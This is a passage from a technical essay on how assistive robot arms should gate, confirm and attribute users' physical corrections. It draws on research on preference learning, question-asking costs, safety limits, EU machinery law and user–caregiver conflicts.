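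An occupational therapist who had not worked on the system tried it on ten invented scenarios. In one, the therapist asked the robot to hold the mouth wipe 3 cm from the face, and the robot refused because this was outside the safety limits. When the therapist asked how close it could come, the robot answered 15 cm. The therapist then asked it to bring the wipe as close as possible, and the robot accepted. Over all ten scenarios, the therapist gave personalisation the top score for success and 4.6 out of 5 for ease.

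Two care recipients, both co-authors, then used the robot at home for six meals. One of them, who has multiple sclerosis and leans forward to take each bite, asked the robot to bring everything as close as possible. It stopped at 7 cm, the closest its limits allowed, but that was still too far, so an experimenter lowered the limit to 6 cm during the meal. The robot was usable only with that extra centimetre, which no one could have known from the laboratory. Without the experimenter, that person would have had to continue with a robot that stopped too far away.

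Range checks also miss changes that are permitted but wrong. The same person asked to use a button to finish a transfer only when taking a sip, but the language model applied the button to the fork and the wipe as well. The new settings were all within range, so the program would accept them, and fixing the mistake took several more requests. The system used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A current model would probably make fewer such mistakes, but a range check would still miss them.

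*Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (Shankar, Ding and Gao, 2026) adds a human to the check. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a kitchen robot and commented on it. Language models turned their comments into rules that selected from preset levels for the robot's speed, its distance from the user and how often it announced what it was doing. A different model then scored ten versions of the rules and picked the best. If no version gets a perfect score, the system stops and flags them for human review.

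The automated check covers only the structure of the rules, such as whether every branch ends in a valid setting. The scoring model is instructed to ignore clinical logic, so a rule that made the robot move fast beside a frightened user could get full marks. Three occupational therapists reviewed the chosen rules separately, and Shankar and colleagues report that the therapists found the rules safe and true to what the users wanted. However, nobody ran the rules on a robot, and the participants had seen the robot only on video.

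Both systems learn to choose among options that people vetted beforehand. A gate can usefully restrict spoken corrections in the same way, so that a misheard remark can cause no more harm than the worst permitted setting. The designer still has to test the settings in combination. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the arm takes a quarter of a second to detect a head movement and stop. It travels about 1 cm before stopping at a speed of 5 cm a second, but 5 cm at 20 cm a second. A closest distance of 6 cm and a speed of 20 cm a second may each be acceptable alone, but together they leave a margin of only 1 cm.

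### Sorting the limits

The designer should fix some limits and let users adjust others. Fixing too many would prevent users from adapting the arm to their needs, but if they can change every limit, five small pushes are enough to remove one. The following procedure sorts limits by what could go wrong and whose knowledge determines the safe value.

1. List every quantity that a correction could change, directly or through the weights, and ask what happens at its extremes.
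2. If a bad value could injure someone before anybody has time to react, fix the limit for everyone.
3. If the safe value depends on the user's body or medical condition, let a clinician set it within the fixed limits.
4. If a bad value would only annoy her or waste her time, leave it to her.
5. For each limit, record the value, the reason for it, which direction counts as stricter and who can relax it.
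6. Test the limits together, to confirm that they are safe in combination and that the arm can still do its everyday tasks.

Applied to the arm with the cup, this might give:

| Limit | Reason | Who can relax it |
|---|---|---|
| Contact force | A hard knock injures at once | Nobody while the arm is in use |
| Speed near the face | No time to react | Nobody while the arm is in use |
| Closest distance to the mouth | Depends on how far she can lean | Clinician |
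| How fast the cup tilts | Depends on how well she swallows | Clinician |
| How much the arm blocks her view | Annoyance | User |
| Side from which the arm approaches | Usually comfort | User |

The last row includes the word "usually" because the side of approach is a clinical matter for someone with a painful shoulder or no sight on one side. Users' accounts support sorting person by person. In interviews for *FEAST*, one person wanted the robot to move as fast as it could until the last moments near the head. Another, who has a tracheostomy (a breathing hole in the neck), has to eat slowly. The robot's limits on expected head positions also follow each user's range of motion. Safety limits depend on the tool as well. Wu and colleagues give 10 cm as an example of the minimum distance from a person when the robot is cutting with a knife, but that minimum would not work for a straw, which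 has to reach the user's mouth.

EU law will soon decide part of the question of fixed limits. Section 1.2.1 of Annex III to the machinery regulation, 2023/1230, requires the manufacturer to set the limits of a control system's safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules in a way that could create a hazard, explicitly including during a learning phase. A machine whose behaviour evolves must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times to keep it safe. Under the text as corrected in 2023, the regulation replaces the 2006 machinery directive on 20 January 2027. Manufacturers should check the consolidated text for later amendments, and an arm sold as a medical device must also meet the EU's medical device rules.

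This would rule out a safety distance that exists only as a learned weight, if weakening that weight could cause an injury. It does not obviously rule out letting a clinician adjust the distance, provided that the manufacturer's risk assessment covered the whole range the clinician can choose from. An experimenter's change from 7 cm to 6 cm during a meal would be harder to defend unless the assessment already allowed for 6 cm.

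ISO 13482, the international safety standard for personal care robots, gives less guidance on learning. Jenamani and colleagues go through the 2014 edition clause by clause and conclude that their robot complies, though this is their own reading and relies heavily on the arm manufacturer's user guide. By their account, the standard requires emergency stops, limits on the workspace, and control of speed and force. One way it addresses wrong autonomous decisions is by restricting the situations in which the robot operates. None of the clauses they discuss covers settings that a robot learns after delivery, so a designer can't rely on compliance alone to show that the limits will still hold after a year of corrections.

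### Tightening and relaxing

Once the limits are sorted, the gate can readily accept corrections that tighten a protected constraint and refuse those that relax one, unless someone with the authority to relax it confirms the change. Wrongly accepting a relaxation is far worse than wrongly accepting a tightening. If the robot wrongly learns to stay further away, the user has to lean more, but if it wrongly learns to come closer, it may hit her.

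The gate needs an exact test for whether a change tightens a safety limit. Lowering the arm's top speed makes it less safe if this also slows its retreat from a head moving toward it. A better test is whether every motion allowed after the change was already allowed before it. A cap on approach speed alone passes this test, but a cap that also slows the retreat may fail, because the arm might now linger where it previously had to back away.

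The rule goes wrong when restrictions accumulate. If each restriction independently rules out 30% of plans, five leave about 17% and ten leave about 3%. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, a competing method generated so many limits that no command could satisfy them all, and the robot often stopped at a barrier that matched nothing in the scene.

A single tightening can leave a user unable to drink. Suppose she can lean 8 cm to reach the cup. One evening the arm startles her, and she pushes it away and tells it not to come so close. Because this tightens the limit, the robot raises its minimum distance from 6 cm to 9 cm at once, without asking her any questions. Now she can't reach the cup, and because undoing the change would relax a clinical limit, she has to wait until the clinician visits on Thursday.

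Three changes to the rule would prevent most of this. The robot should store her own tightening separately from the clinician's limit, so that she can always undo it as far as 6 cm without asking anyone. Before accepting a tightening, it should check in simulation that it can still complete her usual tasks, and hold the correction if it can't. A tightening should also still have to pass the check for accidents. Otherwise, a user whose spasms tend to fling her arm outward would gradually shut the robot out of its workspace. None of this applies during the current delivery, when the arm backs off if she pushes it away.

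### Does protection become paternalism?

Disabled people have good reason to be wary of a machine that overrides their choices for their own good. Other adults can drink scalding coffee in a moving car without a clinician's approval. If a user understands the risk and clearly asks for a cup to be brought 1 cm closer, a robot that refuses is overruling her decision about her own body.

Some comments from disabled users support this objection. *Robot-Assisted Social Dining as a White Glove Service* (Kashyap, Morkute and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) asked six people who need help with eating to imagine a robot that would go to restaurants with them. They wanted high-level control over it and felt that too much automation could be restrictive. Several described the robot as an extension of their body. One person interviewed for *FEAST* said that pressing a switch and then waiting made them feel "no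 longer in control". Another called safety "the most important part". These people were talking about control and safety in general, and neither study asked whether a robot should be able to refuse to relax a limit.

*Responsible Personalisation* (2026), which offers guidance for designers, similarly recommends that users and those who care for vulnerable users be able to override robot behaviour they find inappropriate or unnecessary, or simply dislike. It also recommends that a robot get human approval before it starts doing things because they are "best" for the user. It acknowledges that needs and preferences can conflict, as when a user with diabetes wants to eat a lot of ice lollies.

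A protected constraint should limit what the arm can do to her, such as how much contact force it can apply, and not what she can do with her own life, such as eating ice lollies. The arm may reasonably remind her about the diabetes if she has asked for reminders, but a designer who stored a dietary rule as a protected constraint would be using a safety mechanism to control her choices.

The other part of the reply is that the gate stops pushes from changing the limit, but doesn't necessarily stop her from changing it another way. A push is weak evidence that she wants to give up a margin of safety, because a spasm or a slumped posture can produce the same push, and five of them can remove the margin without her noticing. If she says she wants the cup at 6 cm, and confirms it when she is rested and not in the middle of a drink, the robot has much better evidence of her decision, and the gate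 then keeps unintended pushes from overriding it.

This reply works less well for the clinical limits, where the user's considered decision may not be enough. The person who needed the fork at 6 cm had spent years working on the robot and understood the risk better than anyone. When a risk falls only on the user, and she can understand and accept it, there is a strong case for letting her decide, with the clinician advising. The case is weaker for contact force, because the manufacturer is responsible for it and a caregiver's hand may also be in the way. Who may change a clinical limit when the user and a caregiver disagree is a separate question.

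The designer can also reduce how much information the robot needs about her. One participant in Kashyap and colleagues' study thought a robot shouldn't have any information about its users' disabilities. A clinician can enter a minimum distance of 6 cm or a slower tilt and keep the medical reason for it only in the clinic's own records.

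## Holding an ambiguous correction and asking for confirmation

Suppose the user pushes the cup down from 40 cm to 30 cm above the tray, and the same push brings it 3 cm closer to her. She meant to push, the robot has features for both height and closeness, and the cup stays well outside the protected distance from her face, so the push passes every check described so far. But it's still unclear whether she wanted the cup lower, closer or both, and whether she wanted this for one drink or for every drink, which leaves six possible lessons. A robot that makes the full update and keeps the result will apply both changes to every drink without having ruled out the other five lessons.

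### Learning only the feature that changed most

In *Learning from Physical Human Corrections, One Feature at a Time* (2018), Bajcsy and colleagues suggested a simple remedy, which is to assume that each push is about one feature. Losey and colleagues later set out the reasoning in full. Someone who wants to change the weight on feature i should push in a way that changes the features in the direction Jᵢ, which is how they would change if the robot replanned with a slightly different θᵢ. The robot scores each feature with

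P(push | i) ∝ exp(|Jᵢ·(Φ_D − Φ_R)|)

and updates only the weight with the highest score. Computing Jᵢ takes too long during a push, so they assume that changing a weight mainly changes its own feature. The robot then simply updates the weight of whichever feature changed most.

The answer depends on how the designer scales the features. Her push changed the height by 10 cm and the closeness by 3 cm, but Losey and colleagues rescale their features so that all are equally sensitive. Suppose the designer treats 50 cm as the full range for height and 10 cm as the full range for closeness. The height then changes by 0.2 and the closeness by 0.3, so the robot learns to bring the cup closer. If every Jᵢ has length 1 and both features are equally likely beforehand, the formula gives closeness a probability of only 52%. The published rule does not account for how narrow this margin is, but a gate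 could hold the correction whenever the top two scores are this close.

Twelve people compared this rule with the full update on a real arm. In one task the arm carried a cup too high, and in the other it also held the cup at the wrong angle. When both weights were wrong, updating one at a time gave more accurate final weights. When only the height was wrong, people were less likely to spoil the angle by accident, but the robot learned the height significantly less well (p < 0.001). In both tasks the robot made fewer updates in the wrong direction, and people reported less need to undo things. How long and how hard people pushed did not differ significantly, so the study doesn't show that the rule would save a weak user any effort.

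### Keeping track of uncertainty

A robot can also keep a record of how sure it is about each weight. Losey and O'Malley (2018), in *Including Uncertainty when Learning from Human Corrections*, do this with a Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. For a single feature, and a preference that stays the same between corrections, their rule becomes

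K = VH / (H²V + N)

θ' = θ + K(Φ_D − Φ_R)

V' = (1 − KH)V

V is the variance of the robot's estimate of the weight, N is the variance of the noise in the user's corrections, and H is how much the planned feature changes when the weight changes. K replaces the fixed step size α.

In the cup example, raising the height weight by 0.1 lowers the plan by 5 cm, so H is −0.5. Suppose the weight starts at 0.20 with a standard deviation of 0.20, and the user's pushes are typically off by 5 cm. Then K is −1.6. A push from 40 cm to 30 cm raises the weight to 0.36, the next plan runs at 32 cm, and the standard deviation falls to about 0.09. If her pushes are typically off by 20 cm instead, K is only −0.4, the weight rises to 0.24, and the next plan runs at 38 cm. Calibration data on how much her pushes vary would therefore make the robot suitably cautious.

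Losey and O'Malley suggest two uses for the variance. While learning, the robot can choose a starting position where the best path depends heavily on the weight it is least sure about, so the next correction is more informative. When nobody is there to correct it, the robot can plan for the least favourable of several plausible sets of weights. For example, if it is unsure whether the user minds coffee passing over a table, it keeps away from the table. In simulations with 48 layouts and no real participants, robots that tracked uncertainty learned faster than one that didn't, even though the simulated person's corrections broke the filter's assumptions about noise.

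The filter is of limited use for an ambiguous push because the formula for V' doesn't contain the push itself. This lets the robot choose an informative starting position in advance, but it also means that a push with two possible meanings reduces the variance exactly as much as a clear one. The filter can therefore identify a weight that has little evidence, but it can't represent that she meant either the height or the closeness. For that, the robot has to keep the possible lessons as separate hypotheses, each with its own probability.

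### When a question is worth its cost

Once the robot has these probabilities, it can compare the expected costs of learning, refusing and asking. Cheng and colleagues give a rule for this, which they call GAVA. Let π be the probability that the correction is right, which here means that the lesson the robot would store is the one the user intended. C_FA and C_FR are the costs of a false acceptance and a false rejection, and C_Q is the cost of a question. She gives a clear answer with probability γ, and a clear answer is accurate with probability η. The expected costs are

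learn: (1 − π)C_FA

refuse: πC_FR

ask: C_Q + (1 − γ)F + γ(1 − η)[πC_FR + (1 − π)C_FA]

F is the smaller of the first two costs because, without a clear answer, the robot either learns or refuses, whichever has the lower cost.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the correction has a 0.7 chance of being right, and that the penalties are 5 for a false acceptance, 1 for a false rejection and 0.3 for asking a question. The user answers clearly 80% of the time, and 90% of those answers are accurate. The expected penalty is 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 for learning and 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 for refusing. For asking, it is 0.3 for the question, plus 0.2 × 0.7 for refusing when the answer is unclear, plus 0.08 × 2.2 for acting on a wrong answer. That totals 0.616, so the robot should ask. If the user is tired and the penalty for a question rises to 0.5, the total for asking becomes 0.816 and the robot should refuse.

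If the effort of answering a question is set at 0.3, the robot should refuse to learn when π is below about 63%, learn when π is above about 90%, and ask in between. At 0.5, it should ask only when π is between about 80% and 84%. A designer who underestimates the effort of answering will build a robot that asks too often.

The rule also covers inspecting the world before deciding. If a check costs C_I and settles the matter with probability ρ, the expected cost of checking first is C_I + (1 − ρ)r, where r is the cost of the best option without the check. For example, the arm's camera might show that the push was a one-off because a visitor was leaning over the tray when she pushed. If looking costs 0.1 and settles half of such cases, the expected cost falls from 0.616 to 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.616 = 0.408, so the robot should look before it asks.

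The rule doesn't suit the user with the cup in two ways. It counts a false rejection once, but if the robot refuses to learn a real preference, the same problem recurs at the next delivery. If the designer counts six deliveries, a false rejection has a loss of 6, refusing has an expected loss of 4.2, and asking has the lowest expected loss, 1.256, even when she is tired. The rule also assumes that the robot must decide now. Holding the correction until she has rested is no worse for her in the meantime than refusing it, because the arm complies with the push and keeps its old weights either way. So when the robot would refuse under the rule only because she is tired, it should usually hold the correction instead.

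Cheng and colleagues tested GAVA in text-only household games, where a simulated speaker made true and false claims about where objects were. The penalty was 1 for each action, 1.75 for a question and 6 for a wrong decision. One version estimated π from where objects usually were in the training games instead of assuming 50%, which lowered the average total penalty by 0.420 in 340 scenarios and by 0.517 in another 308. This version made four factual errors in each set. A robot that used the same estimates but never inspected or asked made 32 errors in the second set.

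The comparison that matters most for an assistive arm was inconclusive. It tested GAVA against a robot that could ask and knew how reliable the answers were, but couldn't inspect anything. GAVA's cost was 0.208 lower on average (95% interval from 0.630 lower to 0.224 higher), and the two tied at 63 of 77 starting points. The study therefore doesn't show that inspecting adds anything to well-calibrated asking.

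The study also used only factual claims, whereas a user's answer about a preference may depend on how the robot asks. It involved no people, and the researchers themselves chose the costs and the speakers' reliability. GAVA is a useful way to lay out the decision, but a designer can't take the numbers for it from this study.

### Evidence on when to ask

Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, argue that a robot deciding whether to ask a question should consider whether the answer will change what it does. A simpler policy, which keeps asking until the robot's uncertainty drops below a threshold, ignores this. If a correction could mean "lower" or "closer" and both lead to almost the same path, the robot doesn't need to know which the user meant. Their method estimates how much better the robot would do after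 hearing the answer, and asks only if the improvement exceeds the penalty for asking. In a simulated kitchen, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences when it had examples from other users. A model trained specifically to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions.

They also tried a question-answering task in which users could correct a wrong answer afterwards. Their method then asked fewer questions and relied more on corrections, which is sensible if corrections take little effort. If a user finds pushing the robot exhausting, the designer has to set a high penalty for later corrections. Otherwise the same calculation will lead the robot to act first and let her fix the result.

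The robot also needs an estimate of the probability π, and a language model's stated confidence is a poor one. In *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, Pathak and Krishna (2026) studied simulated robots that had failed at a task and had to either act on their own diagnosis or ask a person. If asking carries a penalty of 3 and a wrong repair adds 10, a robot should ask when its diagnosis has less than a 59% chance of being right. That threshold rises to 82% if the penalty for asking is 1, and falls to 24% if it is 6. The six models they tested, all fairly small, didn't ask more or less often when this penalty changed, and their confidence didn't predict whether they were right. In half of the cases where the researchers varied the prompt, moving "cannot be determined" from the end of the answer list to the start reduced its use from 78–100% to 0–6%.

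When the models did ask, their accuracy rose to between 70% and 81%, roughly the accuracy of the simulated person who answered. Asking helped, but the models were bad at deciding when to ask. Pathak and Krishna recommend basing that decision on measured accuracy and stated costs. The gate would therefore record how often the robot's guess about an ambiguous push matched what the user later said, and use that rate as π.

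*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) provides better evidence about how much a robot's questions burden users. In an online study, 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists simulating such limitations and 89 other people answered a feeding robot's questions, in some conditions while doing another task. Average workload, on a scale built from their ratings, was 0.40 for the first two groups together and 0.36 for the others. The difference was statistically significant but small compared with the spread within each group, about 0.28. A designer would therefore learn more about a user's workload by measuring it than by knowing that she is disabled.

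Banerjee and colleagues then built a robot that predicts how much workload a question will add, based on the type of question, the questions before it and what else the person is doing. The robot asks when the risk of choosing the wrong way to pick up food outweighs that workload. Nineteen people, one of them with multiple sclerosis, tried it with real food. It succeeded 26% more often than a robot that never asked, and raised workload 47% less than one that always asked.

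In their simulations, though, the robot asked fewer questions when it used the workload model trained on the people with limitations and the therapists, and its average task score was 0.34, compared with 0.67 for the model trained on everyone else. A robot that never asked scored 0.29, and one that always asked scored 0.73. How far the score falls depends on how heavily the designer weighs workload against success, but a robot that asks disabled people fewer questions to reduce their workload can feed them less successfully.

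Comparisons of how much help robots need also depend on how help is counted. Yuan and colleagues tested their method on a real robot arm that put cups into bins. It needed human help at 6% of time steps, compared with 10% when people stepped in whenever they chose and 16% when disagreement between policies triggered the request. But they counted each question as a single time step, which may understate the burden on someone who answers slowly.

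He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *PACT*, make questions more expensive. They simulated robots helping people over several days and scored them by

accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that is right 90% of the time and asks at every second step scores 0.6, which is worse than one that never asks and is right 70% of the time. Robots that could ask generally had higher accuracy and scores than robots that couldn't. He and colleagues also limit how many questions the robot can ask, and once it reaches the limit, it acts on its best guess. A gate should instead hold the correction at that point, because a wrong guess about a lasting preference would affect later deliveries too.

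### A procedure for holding a correction

The following procedure applies these results to the arm with the cup.

1. The arm follows the push for the rest of the delivery, within its safety limits, and leaves the weights unchanged.
2. The robot saves the feature changes, the time, what was on the tray and who was nearby, along with each possible lesson and its probability.
3. It checks whatever it can without the user, such as whether something was in the way.
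4. It waits until she has finished drinking and the arm is at rest, then decides whether a question is worth its cost.
5. It asks one question, which she can answer with a switch, her gaze or her voice.
6. If the answer is clear, it runs the safety check on the lesson she chose, applies it and tells her what has changed.
7. If she says she isn't sure or doesn't answer, the correction stays on hold.
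8. If she makes a similar correction later, the robot adds it to the one on hold and doesn't ask a separate question.
9. If enough deliveries pass without a repeat, the hold expires. The robot discards the lesson and keeps a record of it in the log.

Waiting for confirmation doesn't have to slow the arm down. *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, a study of agents that share one person's attention, points out that an agent can keep working while it waits.

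The question should reduce the six possible lessons to a few choices. The delivery is over by the time the robot asks, so the question only needs to cover future ones. The robot could ask, "From now on, how should I carry your cup?" and offer "lower", "as before", "another way" and "not sure". "As before" covers both a push she meant for one drink and a push she didn't intend. *ProCompNav* (2026), a study of how robots should ask about objects they are looking for, also lets people answer "don't know" and plays a sound when a question is ready.

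If the user answers with a single switch, the screen highlights each option in turn and she presses when it reaches the one she wants. If each option is lit for two seconds and her press takes three, she will select the wrong one. The designer should base the interval on her slowest usual response during calibration and let her cancel a choice. If she answers by gaze, she has to look at an option to read it, so a glance can't count as an answer. The robot should require a longer look, then a look at a separate "confirm" target. With either method, the robot should weigh the time and effort of answering when it decides whether to ask.

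Batching corrections reduces the number of questions the robot asks and can make asking unnecessary. Suppose the robot is holding three pushes that lowered the cup by 10, 9 and 11 cm. The first also brought it 3 cm closer, the second moved it 2 cm away and the third left the distance unchanged. Only the height changed consistently, so she probably meant the height. Merker and colleagues use a related idea with demonstrations, treating the variance of a feature as evidence of whether the person was attending to it. *Learning Human Objectives from Sequences of Physical Corrections* (2021) also argues for interpreting linked corrections together. If she pushes the cup down and then nudges it away from herself, the two corrections together show that she didn't want it closer. If two explanations fit the pushes equally well, changing the scene can sometimes distinguish them, as in *Environment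 Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*.

When a held correction expires should depend on how many chances the user has had to repeat it. Suppose there is a 70% chance that she wants the cup lower permanently, and that she would push it down at 80% of deliveries if she does and 5% if she doesn't. After three deliveries without a push, the chance that she wants it lower permanently falls to about 2%, and the robot can let the hold expire. But if she is tired and would push at only 40% of deliveries even if she wants it lower, the chance is still 37%. Deliveries when she is tired should therefore count for less.

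The robot should never treat silence as a yes. The user may be silent for reasons unrelated to what she wants: her mouth may be full, or she may be asleep, have missed the question or be unable to reach the switch. In the earlier example, she gives no clear answer 20% of the time. If the robot learned from the correction in those cases, the expected loss from asking would rise from 0.616 to 0.776, and it would do better to refuse without asking. The robot also should not automatically accept a caregiver's answer in place of hers, and the next check covers who may confirm what.

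### How confirmation fails

Even a clear "yes" can be poor evidence. GAVA assumes that answers are equally accurate whether the correction was right or wrong, but someone who has got used to agreeing will confirm bad lessons as well as good ones. Suppose this person says yes to 95% of right lessons and 60% of wrong ones. If the lesson initially had a 70% chance of being right, a yes raises that only to about 79%. Learning would then have an expected loss of 1.07, compared with 0.79 for refusing, so the robot should still refuse.

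The table shows how each problem changes the expected cost of asking in the earlier example, if the robot always follows her answer. Refusing without asking has an expected cost of 0.7.

| Situation | Expected cost of asking |
|---|---|
| Answers 90% accurate, question costs 0.3 | 0.616 |
| She is tired, so the question costs 0.5 | 0.816 |
| The robot treats silence as a yes | 0.776 |
| She usually says yes, right or wrong | 1.188 |

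Fatigue also builds up over a day. In this example, a question is worth asking only if its burden on the user is below about 0.38. If the first question has a burden of 0.30 and each question adds 0.05 to the burden of the next, the robot should stop after two. It should ask about the corrections where the answer would make the most difference, which may not be the most recent ones.

A leading question can produce the same false agreement in someone who isn't tired. *PARAssist* (Aliasghari and Nejat, 2026) describes a robot that turns its best guess into a question, such as whether the user wants it to bring a cup, and can add its reason for the guess. Such a question is easy to answer when the guess is right. But "You pushed the cup down, so shall I carry it lower from now on?" gives the user a reason to agree before she has thought about it. The robot should offer the choices first and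 give its reason only if she asks.

The robot can make habitual agreement less harmful by asking the user to choose between two deliveries, in random order, instead of asking a yes-or-no question. If she picks at random a fifth of the time and correctly otherwise, she is right 90% of the time whichever delivery she prefers, as the rule assumes. The designer can also test for the habit by occasionally having the robot ask a question with a known answer, such as whether she wants the cup carried higher when she has just asked for it lower. These checks also use up her patience, so they should be rare, and she should know about them in advance. If she often says yes to them, the robot should stop relying on spoken confirmation and wait for her to repeat the correction on another day.

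## When the user and a caregiver correct the robot in opposite directions

Suppose the user wants the cup 10 cm above the tray, so that she can see the television over it. Her caregiver keeps a 25 cm bottle on the tray and wants the cup at 30 cm to clear it. Both correct the arm on purpose, the robot has a feature for height, and neither height breaks a safety limit, so every correction passes the earlier checks. If the robot doesn't record who made each correction, it will treat them all as coming from the same person.

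In the earlier example, each push moved the plan halfway to where the person put the cup. If the user and caregiver take turns, the planned height ends up alternating between about 17 cm and 23 cm. With a smaller step size, it settles near 20 cm, which neither of them chose. At that height, the cup still blocks her view and hits the bottle.

The result also depends on how often each person corrects the robot. If the caregiver makes three corrections for each of the user's, the height settles near 25 cm, so a user who tires easily has less influence because she makes fewer corrections. Exaggerating also shifts the result. If they correct equally often but the caregiver always pushes the cup up to 50 cm, the average is 30 cm, which is what he wanted. To bring it back to 10 cm, the user would have to push the cup 30 cm below the top of the tray.

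*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves a related result about the feedback used to train language models. If a method pools people's feedback without recording relevant differences between those people, it in effect combines their preferences by Borda count, a voting rule that gives an option one point for each alternative a voter ranks below it. People then have an incentive to misreport what they want.

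The disagreement can also look like noise. Suppose each person's corrections vary by about 3 cm around their own target, but the pooled corrections vary by more than 10 cm. If the robot used the pooled figure in the Kalman filter described earlier, it would move its plan only 48% of the way to a first correction, compared with 92% if it used the 3 cm figure. It would learn slowly from both people because it treated their disagreement as random error.

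### Recording who made each correction

Most methods for learning objectives from behaviour assume a single expert with one fixed objective, as *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out. When there are several objectives, the robot has to match each piece of behaviour to the one that produced it. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) calls this the data association problem and notes that it gets harder when the number of objectives is unknown.

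A robot can try to separate the conflicting corrections afterwards by sorting them into groups. Rajasekaran, Zhang and Fu (2017), in *Inverse Reinforce Learning with Nonparametric Behavior Clustering*, describe a method that alternates between grouping demonstrations and learning one objective per group, and they tried it on simulated drivers. This is a reasonable way to use an old log. But in the simulated tasks of *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), both the groups and the learned objectives got worse when behaviours overlapped or the assumed number of groups was wrong. The groups also may not correspond to people. The robot could split one user's corrections into two groups because she likes her tea carried lower than her water, or combine a user's and a caregiver's because they agree about nearly everything.

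Recording who made a correction is much easier at the time. A breath through the user's sip-and-puff straw is almost certainly hers. The robot can compare a voice with recordings of the people in the household, and a camera on the arm can often show whose hand is pushing. A correction from the wheelchair joystick is less certain to be hers, because a caregiver standing beside her can reach it. The log should therefore include a confidence level for each identification and allow "unknown" as an entry.

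Mistakes about who made a correction do more harm than you would expect from their number. In a hypothetical week, caregivers make 30 corrections, the user makes 10, and the robot wrongly records a tenth of the caregivers' corrections as hers. Then 3 of the 13 corrections in her record are the caregivers', and her learned height drifts from 10 cm to nearly 15 cm. It would be safer to leave doubtful corrections out of her record until someone confirms who made them.

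The user may ask her caregiver to lower the robot's arm because she can't reach it, so the log needs to show both who pushed the arm and who wanted the change. A button marked "for her" would let the caregiver record this, but he could also use it to record his own wishes as hers, so the robot should check these entries with her later.

### Keeping separate profiles

If the robot records who made each correction, it can keep a separate set of weights for each person. Each set is then learned from less data, a drawback that *Inferring Personalized Bayesian Embeddings for Learning from Heterogeneous Demonstration* (2019) notes about learning one model per group. The paper also describes an early study in which pilots flew the same flight plan so differently that it was more practical to learn from a single flight and discard the rest.

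A middle course is to estimate each objective separately but start every estimate from the same assumption, an approach that *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* attributes to Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf. For the arm, a new caregiver's profile could start as a copy of the user's and change only for features the caregiver has corrected, so that the robot assumes the two agree until it has evidence that they don't.

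The arm should follow the caregiver's profile only when it does tasks for him, such as handing him a towel. If it switched to his profile whenever he was in the room, the user's cup would travel differently depending on who was on shift. For deliveries to the user, his profile serves only as a record of what he has asked for.

Comparing the two profiles may show that they don't conflict. In *Multi-User Personalisation in Human-Robot Interaction* (Civit, Andriella and colleagues, 2025), each person can want an option, reject it or be indifferent to it. If some people want one option and the others don't mind, there is no conflict. The caregiver with the bottle may not care about height once the bottle is somewhere else. The robot can't learn this from a push to 30 cm, but it can ask the caregiver, who can probably answer without much effort. This spares the user another question.

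### Rules for choosing between them

When the conflict is real, the designer needs a rule for resolving it. *Robots as Mediators to Resolve Multi-User Preference Conflicts*, by Civit, Stower and colleagues, lists nine things a robot could do, including choosing at random, alternating in proportion to the strength of each preference, and talking with everyone until they agree, but it does not test any of them. The table compares the rules that seem most relevant to the arm.

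| Rule | Height in the example | What speaks for it | How it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest correction wins | 10 or 30 cm, depending on who pushed last | Simple, and keeps up with changes of mind | Favours whoever finds pushing easiest |
| User always outranks caregiver | 10 cm | Predictable, and she lives with the result | Ignores what a caregiver knows or risks |
| Caregiver always outranks user | 30 cm | May protect someone who can't judge a danger | Lets his convenience override her comfort |
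| Authority by subject | 10 cm, if height counts as comfort | Gives each decision to whoever knows most about it | People dispute which subject a decision belongs to |
| Weigh the reasons | Depends on the scores | Takes account of why people disagree | Favours whoever gives more reasons or sets the scores |
| Hold until they agree | Whatever it was before | The robot overrules nobody for good | Whoever likes the current setting can refuse to agree |

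A robot with a large step size follows the first rule by default. The rule is a poor choice for this user because a caregiver who adjusts the arm before going home at eight in the evening decides how it behaves for the rest of the night, when the user is most tired and least able to push it back.

Always ranking one person above the other fails in a different way. In an example from Civit and colleagues' paper on mediation, a nutritionist has told a home robot that its user should eat less sugar, and the user asks for a soda. If the robot always sides with the nutritionist, the user may lose trust in it and fetch the soda anyway. If it always sides with the user, her health may suffer. Civit and colleagues suggest that the robot offer water and explain why, then tell the nutritionist how the user reacted, which might lead to an agreed number of sodas a week.

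Dividing authority by subject is the most promising starting point because it follows a division of knowledge that already exists. The user knows whether the cup blocks her view. A clinician is more likely to know whether she can swallow thin liquids safely. Stegner, Senft and Mutlu, in *Factors that Affect Personalization of Robots for Older Adults*, draw on two field studies in a senior living facility and give thickened drinks and low-sugar diets as needs that a robot could do serious harm by ignoring. The division is harder to apply when someone presents a preference as a medical need. A caregiver who wants the arm to move faster because he is busy can say that slow meals are bad for her digestion, and the robot cannot check this. The robot should therefore accept a new clinical limit only from a named clinician.

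Stegner and colleagues also conclude that a robot has to fit into the existing hierarchy of control between caregivers and residents. This is probably right about what makes a robot workable in a care home, but it is more doubtful as a principle for a gate, because a person may want a robot arm in order to depend less on that hierarchy.

*COMMET* (2025) treats a second person's attempt to command a busy home robot as a distinct type of conflict, and has a language model choose a response based on five of the user's earlier choices. This ties the decision to the user, but if she gave way to her caregiver all five times because she was too tired to argue, the model will predict that she prefers to give way.

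### Scoring reasons for and against

Civit, Andriella and colleagues offer the most detailed method for weighing reasons. It comes from a branch of AI called argumentation, which represents a disagreement as a network of arguments. Each argument has a base score τ between 0 and 1, which is its strength before other arguments support or attack it. The robot's options are also arguments, and they all start with the same base score.

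The method first adds up the strengths of an argument's supporters and subtracts those of its attackers:

E = total support − total attack

It then computes the argument's final strength σ with a formula called the quadratic energy model:

if E is positive, σ = τ + (1 − τ) × E² / (1 + E²)

otherwise, σ = τ − τ × E² / (1 + E²)

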